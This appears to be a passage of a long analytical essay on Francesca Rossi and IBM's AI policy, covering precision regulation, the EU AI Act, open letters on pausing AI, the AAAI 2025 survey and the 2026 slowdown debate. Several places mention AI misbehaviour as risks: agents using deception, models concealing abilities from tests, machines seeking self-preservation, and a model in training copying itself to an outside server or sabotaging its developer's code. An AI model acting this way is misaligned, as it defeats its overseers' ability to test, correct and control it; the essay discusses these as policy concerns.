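A bank can test its loan decisions for bias, but it usually can't inspect or clean the data behind a model it has bought. If a thousand companies build on the same faulty model, it makes more sense to require one developer to fix the fault than to hope all thousand notice it. IBM accepts part of this point, since Montgomery asked Congress to make developers disclose information about training data and performance. The dispute is over what else developers should have to do.

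The white paper is also more useful to companies than to legislators. For each risk, it answers the question "Why is this a concern?" When the risk is a person using a model solely to harm people, the answer lists the fines, damaged reputations, disruption and other legal consequences that businesses could face, but doesn't mention the victims.

In March 2025 the board extended the list to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. IBM's *AI agents* (2025), which Rossi also sponsored, includes only risks that agents create or make worse. It traces these risks to a few features of agents, which act without continuous oversight, select their own tools, and may take irreversible actions. The new risks include calling a tool with the wrong settings, repeating useless actions in a loop, and passing confidential information to other tools. Misaligned behaviour, such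 as using deception to reach a goal, is among the risks that agents make worse.

The board also warns that responsibility is harder to assign when the parts of an agent come from different vendors, and that perhaps nobody has enough information to tell whether the whole system complies with the law. Rossi and Mattei had similarly noted in 2018 that components within ethical limits could form a system that exceeds them. This is a problem for precision regulation because the deployer answerable for an agent may have bought every part of it from someone else.

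### Licences and open models

IBM also opposes licensing, under which a developer would need government permission to build or release certain models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for the most capable models at the Senate hearing where Montgomery testified. IBM replied in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* that licensing would raise costs, hurt small and open-source developers, and risk "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

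That is a strong objection to licensing every model, but a weaker one to licensing only the few most expensive models, which small developers can't afford to train anyway. IBM has a stake in the outcome, since it releases its Granite models openly and sells products and services around them. When IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open development, O'Brien (2023) observed that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying for rules that would work in their favour. This applied to both sides of the licensing dispute.

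In an interview with Axios, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna called for US federal legislation and said he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed. One national law would be simpler for companies than fifty state ones. But without a federal law in place, the moratorium could have left some of the high-risk uses that IBM wants regulated without specific rules.

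### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a forum where competing companies could work on responsible AI with researchers and civil society. Rossi was a founding director and represented IBM. An earlier board included people from Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. The Partnership announced the end of Rossi's term when it appointed three new directors, including Roslyn Docktor, who leads IBM's work on technology policy.

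The Partnership publishes research and guidance, neither of which is binding. In 2019 it examined the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. It set out ten requirements for such tools and reported that most of the experts it consulted thought they weren't ready to inform decisions about detaining people. In 2023 it published a voluntary code of practice for synthetic media, such as AI-generated video.

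Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically. It was also campaigning for bans on some uses of facial recognition, which the Partnership was unlikely to endorse because its members included sellers of the technology.

A forum like the Partnership can still be useful if its members learn from one another, though that influence is hard to see from outside. IBM's best-known change, its withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition, is weak evidence of it. The withdrawal came four months before Access Now left the Partnership, and Montgomery credited IBM's internal board.

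Rossi's other international posts have also been advisory. Her IBM Research biography lists her as co-chair of the OECD's expert group on AI futures and of the responsible AI working group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. She sat on the Global Partnership's steering committee. The World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics published a case study of IBM's ethics programme, including the board she co-chairs. IBM was one of the first two companies to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 pledge backed by the Vatican.

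### From European guidelines to European law

Rossi's European work began with AI4People, a group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2018 she and the other members proposed five principles: AI should do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy, be just, and be "explicable". The first four came from medical ethics. The fifth meant that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

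That year the European Commission appointed both Floridi and Rossi to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements. They were voluntary, but most of them reappeared in the AI Act as duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit:

| Requirement in 2019 | What the AI Act does for high-risk systems |
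| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Requires that people can oversee and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Sets standards for data; leaves privacy mostly to existing law |
| Transparency | Requires documentation, logs and instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Requires checks for bias in the data |
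| Societal and environmental well-being | Relies mostly on voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Requires risk management and assessment before sale |

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member of the expert group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they were published. His task had been to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry representatives and other members had insisted on removing the term, and that the final text used only "critical concerns" instead. He called this "ethics washing", meaning that industry was using ethical debate to distract the public and delay real regulation. By his count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists. Even so, he considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

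Metzinger's account of how the red lines disappeared deserves weight because he was a member of the expert group. His prediction about regulation has held up less well. Two months after the guidelines, the group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring and several other practices. When the bans appeared in the draft law, IBM (2021) supported them in its submission to the Commission and praised the Commission for following the expert group's main recommendations. The Act excludes military AI, however, so autonomous weapons never became a red line. For the more than five years between the guidelines and the first binding bans, companies could also cite the principles without facing a penalty for ignoring them.

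IBM lobbied over the details of the Act, and some of its objections were sound. The draft required training data to be "free of errors", which is impossible in practice, and legislators softened the requirement by adding "to the best extent possible". IBM also objected to treating every use of AI in human resources as high-risk. The final Act exempts some narrow tasks, so a tool that only files applications need not meet the same standards as one that ranks applicants.

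Other requests would mainly have protected IBM. The company asked that suppliers of general-purpose tools and pre-trained models not count as "providers", who carry most of the duties, and noted that many of its own products were general-purpose tools. Suppliers can't foresee every use of their tools, but those that make pre-trained models do choose the data and the training method. Legislators decided to regulate general-purpose models, and IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* names the company's own Granite as an example of one. IBM also wanted to delete the authorities' power to demand source code, but that power survived in a limited form.

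When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, IBM (2024) nevertheless issued a press release welcoming it and offering its watsonx.governance software to help clients comply.

Unlike the guidelines, the Act is backed by fines, which for using a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems contain most of what the expert group asked for, and most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

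## Present harms, long-term risk and calls to slow AI down

The European rules apply mostly to AI that companies sell or use. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies called for slowing an earlier stage, the development of new models. In November Rossi said that slowing development was impossible. She said this as someone familiar with long-term risk, since she began her work on ethics among people who worry about it a great deal, and with funding from them.

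### Trust, from 2015 to 2019

As an adviser to the Future of Life Institute, Rossi signed both of its 2015 open letters. The first, in January, called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The second, in July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. It sought to prohibit one use of AI rather than the technology itself, a distinction she has kept to ever since. In 2016 she took part in a 22-day colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. According to Kumar, the programme included a workshop on making AI systems easier to understand without making them less capable.

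Her own writing from these years is mostly about trust. In a 2016 briefing for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Potential Benefits and Ethical Considerations*, she argued that society will get the benefits of AI only if people can trust it. She expected that trust to come from repeated experience, much as people learned that a cash machine will register a deposit. She added that experience must be backed by good practice, including respect for social norms, protection of privacy and clear responsibility for what algorithms do. Her essay *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* extended the argument from the technology to the companies that make it. *Il confine del futuro* (2019), her book for general readers in Italy, is subtitled "Can we trust artificial intelligence?"

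People can learn from repeated experience with cash machines because the machines fail often enough and the failures do little harm. People who worry about long-term risk are most concerned about cases where such experience is a poor guide, such as a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster, or one that behaves well only while somebody is testing it.

In February 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held their first joint conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New Orleans. Rossi chaired it with economist Jason Furman, law professor Gary Marchant and philosopher Huw Price. Price had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the conference had a link to long-term concerns from the start, though it became better known for work on immediate harms.

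### A statement without a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The NZ Herald reported that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed it, citing "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems.

Soon afterwards, 19 current, past and incoming AAAI presidents signed *Working Together on Our Future with AI*. Rossi, then president, signed first. The others included her successor, Stephen Smith, and past presidents going back to Ed Feigenbaum, who held the post in 1980. They signed as individuals, not for their institutions.

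The presidents asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to let university researchers work with corporate models and to share information about safety and fairness. They also urged AAAI's own members to do more on the short-term and longer-term effects of AI, but they did not ask anyone to stop training AI systems.

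The two documents also describe different dangers. The presidents listed errors, bias, loss of privacy, malicious users and effects on jobs, while the pause letter also raised the possibility that humanity might lose control of its civilisation. Supporting the presidents' statement did not imply opposing the pause, since Bart Selman, Rossi's predecessor as president, signed both documents.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It proposed no particular policy.

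Rossi set out her own policy that October in a memo to the Italian parliament, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Rossi, 2023). In it, she repeats IBM's case for regulating uses of AI, with bias as the example. She argues that people can properly find and reduce bias only in the more specific models built on top of a general model, where the purpose and context are known.

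This is largely right about bias, but not about every risk. For instance, a general model's ability to break into computer systems exists, and can be measured, before anyone builds a product with it.

The same memo describes value alignment as an open problem and research as essential to reducing risk. Rossi also concedes that consulting everyone affected by AI may seem to slow technology down, but she argues that it is a faster route to the real goal of human progress. So by 2023 she already accepted that good governance might delay a technology, if the delay served some purpose.

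### The debate in Cannes

Rossi debated the pause in February 2024 at a festival in Cannes, where the question was "Should we slow down research on AI?" She and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun had said a year earlier that he was "all for regulating products" but saw no point in regulating research, according to VentureBeat.

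Brakel said that humanity had already decided to handle some technologies, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research, with special care. Rossi objected to the nuclear comparison, arguing that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI can be applied in many ways (Wodecki, 2024, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*). She and LeCun accepted rules for products and deployments, but thought that restricting research could make AI less safe because research is "a tool to mitigate the risk of AI".

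Rossi is right that AI as a whole is not like a bomb. A closer comparison might be enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a weapon. Governments control it at the source despite its peaceful uses, because it would be too late to act once somebody had misused it. The real disagreement is about whether the largest AI models are like uranium in this respect, and the variety of their uses does not settle that question.

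Her point about research is stronger against a general ban than against the 2023 pause letter, which covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories wanted researchers to spend the pause making existing systems safer. Some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, which is a reason both to keep building them and to build them slowly.

LeCun added that talk of extinction would distract people from harms already taking place. Brakel answered that such talk had brought those harms more attention, and pointed to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, both of which covered bias as well as the most powerful models. They show that governments can address present harms and long-term risks at once, though two examples don't prove a general rule.

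### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The largest project of Rossi's AAAI presidency was a study of where AI research was heading. She picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report covering 17 topics. AAAI also surveyed the wider research community about the same topics and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

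The best-known result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Of those who answered, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so TechSpot was probably oversimplifying when it reported this as the view of 76% of all 475. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

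According to a summary by the AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Some wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems. Most either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. Respondents who thought a halt was unenforceable may still have wanted one.

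The forecast about scaling looks much less secure now than it did in early 2025. By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not strictly refute the 76%, because there is no agreed test for general intelligence, and people can argue about whether the newer systems, which owe a good deal to reinforcement learning as well as to scale, count as a "current approach". But it would be unwise to base a safety policy on the assumption that the doubters were right.

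Some critics of scaling also worry about safety. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who criticised "the vast investments in scaling" when the survey came out, wrote the report's chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon. They argue that if machines become more capable than people, and people cannot specify objectives correctly, the machines will very likely pursue the wrong ones. Almost any objective also gives a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Conitzer and Russell describe current alignment methods as "extremely brittle".

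They also reject the division between "ethics" researchers, who study present harms, and "safety" researchers, who study future ones. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is unsafe today, and building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. They trace the division partly to the field's history. After the field repeatedly over-promised and collapsed, academics learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

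Their survey respondents gave more weight to familiar problems. Misinformation was a pressing concern for 75%, privacy for 59% and responsibility for 49%. Even so, 56% thought the two communities should coordinate better.

None of these figures measures Rossi's own opinion. In her signed introduction, she takes no position on scaling or a halt, but she warns that rivalry between companies and countries may impair global governance and calls for international cooperation. In December 2025 she moderated a video discussion of AGI between Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the computer scientist Holger Hoos, which AIhub lists in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

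### What "slowing down" meant in 2026

The question became more urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI had also disclosed new and worrying behaviour in some of its models. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) explains that the company leaders did not mean a halt, or a moratorium until better controls existed. The proposals under discussion were more limited:

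- Companies would announce the training of an experimental model in advance, and stop for further checks if it proved especially powerful.
- A model that crossed a set threshold in coding or other complex tasks would need deeper safety tests and an independent evaluation before release.
- Outsiders would examine how a company trains a model, what the model is learning to do and what safeguards are in place, starting early in development. This was Amodei's main proposal.
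- Governments might limit the computing power that any one company could use for training.

Il Post doubted that fierce competitors could voluntarily coordinate the first three, and the Trump administration opposed new rules. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for or that a model conceals.

Rossi gave her view of the debate in an October interview with the Italian magazine Formiche. The interviewer asked which risks are already present but underrated. As Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, records, she named four:

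- **Discrimination.** Systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequality in jobs, credit and health care, often in ways that are hard to detect.
- **Information.** Beyond individual falsehoods, people may lose confidence that they can establish what is true.
- **Over-reliance.** People who depend uncritically on machines may slowly lose the ability to judge, learn and decide. Rossi thought this was perhaps the most underrated of all.
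- **Work.** There is much discussion of how many jobs AI will transform and far less of how to train people and redesign their roles.

The question was about harms already here, so Rossi's answer doesn't show that she is unconcerned about loss of control. Earlier in the interview, she said that no country wants systems that escape control.

She also told Formiche that safety and competitiveness do not conflict. This is plausible for many of IBM's customers. A bank has to answer for the loans its software refuses, so it will pay for software it can trust. The claim is less plausible for companies racing to build the most capable model, because three more months of testing can mean releasing after a rival. If the two never conflicted, Amodei would have had little reason to ask the whole industry to slow down, because Anthropic could have done so alone and profited.

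### Is a slowdown impossible?

On 26 November, at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, Rossi said that "stopping or slowing a global process is impossible" (Pulcini, 2026, *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*). According to a longer passage of the agency's text in Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026), part of her reasoning was that some people may agree with a slowdown and others may not, and that slowing new capabilities treats their development as separate from that of governance.

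The first reason is strong, because a company that slows down alone may hand its lead to a less careful one. President Trump made the same argument about countries when he said that slowing down would favor China. Even if governments signed an agreement, each would need some way to check that the others were not training larger models in secret. In September, the legal scholar Marco Bassini took a related view in *Se l'Ai fa paura la soluzione non è fermarla* (2026). He accepts that concerns about AI are well founded but argues that slowing down will not resolve the uncertainties, and that ethics and law are needed.

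But those who want a coordinated slowdown already know that countries and companies disagree, and they propose coordination as the remedy. Governments have restrained global industries before, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Training the most advanced models also takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. An agreement might still fail or come too late, but "impossible" is much too strong a word for a problem of bargaining and verification.

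Rossi's own October interview supports this. Asked about shared rules between the United States and China, she said that dialogue was complex but "not impossible". She thought the two countries could converge on technical standards, testing methods and safety practices, because both want to avoid systems that escape control. If they agreed on a test for that risk, they could also agree to stop training any model that fails it until the problem is fixed, which would be a slowdown.

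One argument could reconcile her two remarks. Countries may agree to share a test, which would disadvantage them little, but not to obey a bad result, which could lose them the lead. That would be a serious argument, but it also means that the agreement she considers possible would be weakest when a test found something dangerous.

Her second reason applies better to a simple pause than to the proposals of 2026. A six-month pause in training achieves little if nobody uses the time to improve safety or write rules. But Amodei wants outside inspectors involved from early in development, which is very close to Rossi's recommendation to build governance into development. They may differ mainly over whether work must stop until a problem found by the inspectors is resolved. Rossi already accepts the power to stop work within a company, as she co-chairs a board that can stop IBM's projects.

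### Risks inside the laboratory

A rule about how AI is used applies only once someone uses a system. But while still in training, a model might copy itself to an outside server, sabotage its developer's code or hide what it can do. At that stage the model has no deployer or customers, and the public may not know it exists. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

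One could defend Rossi's approach by counting a laboratory's internal work with AI as a use. A company that lets AI agents write its code and run its experiments has deployed them, even if it never sells them, and the possible harm is great enough to justify strict rules. This would keep the principle that regulation should follow risk, but make it much less attractive to companies, because regulators would have to inspect laboratories and judge models that aren't part of any product.

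Her November formula of building governance into development could address these risks in a way that her 2023 advice to the Italian parliament could not, but that would depend on who does the governing. An internal board can act early and knows the technology, but its members work for the company that would lose money if they said no. This is why Amodei's proposal for independent inspectors matters, and why Brakel wanted a public agency to oversee the European rules. Brakel also warned in Cannes that companies had moved their European headquarters to Dublin because the local data-protection regulator was weak.
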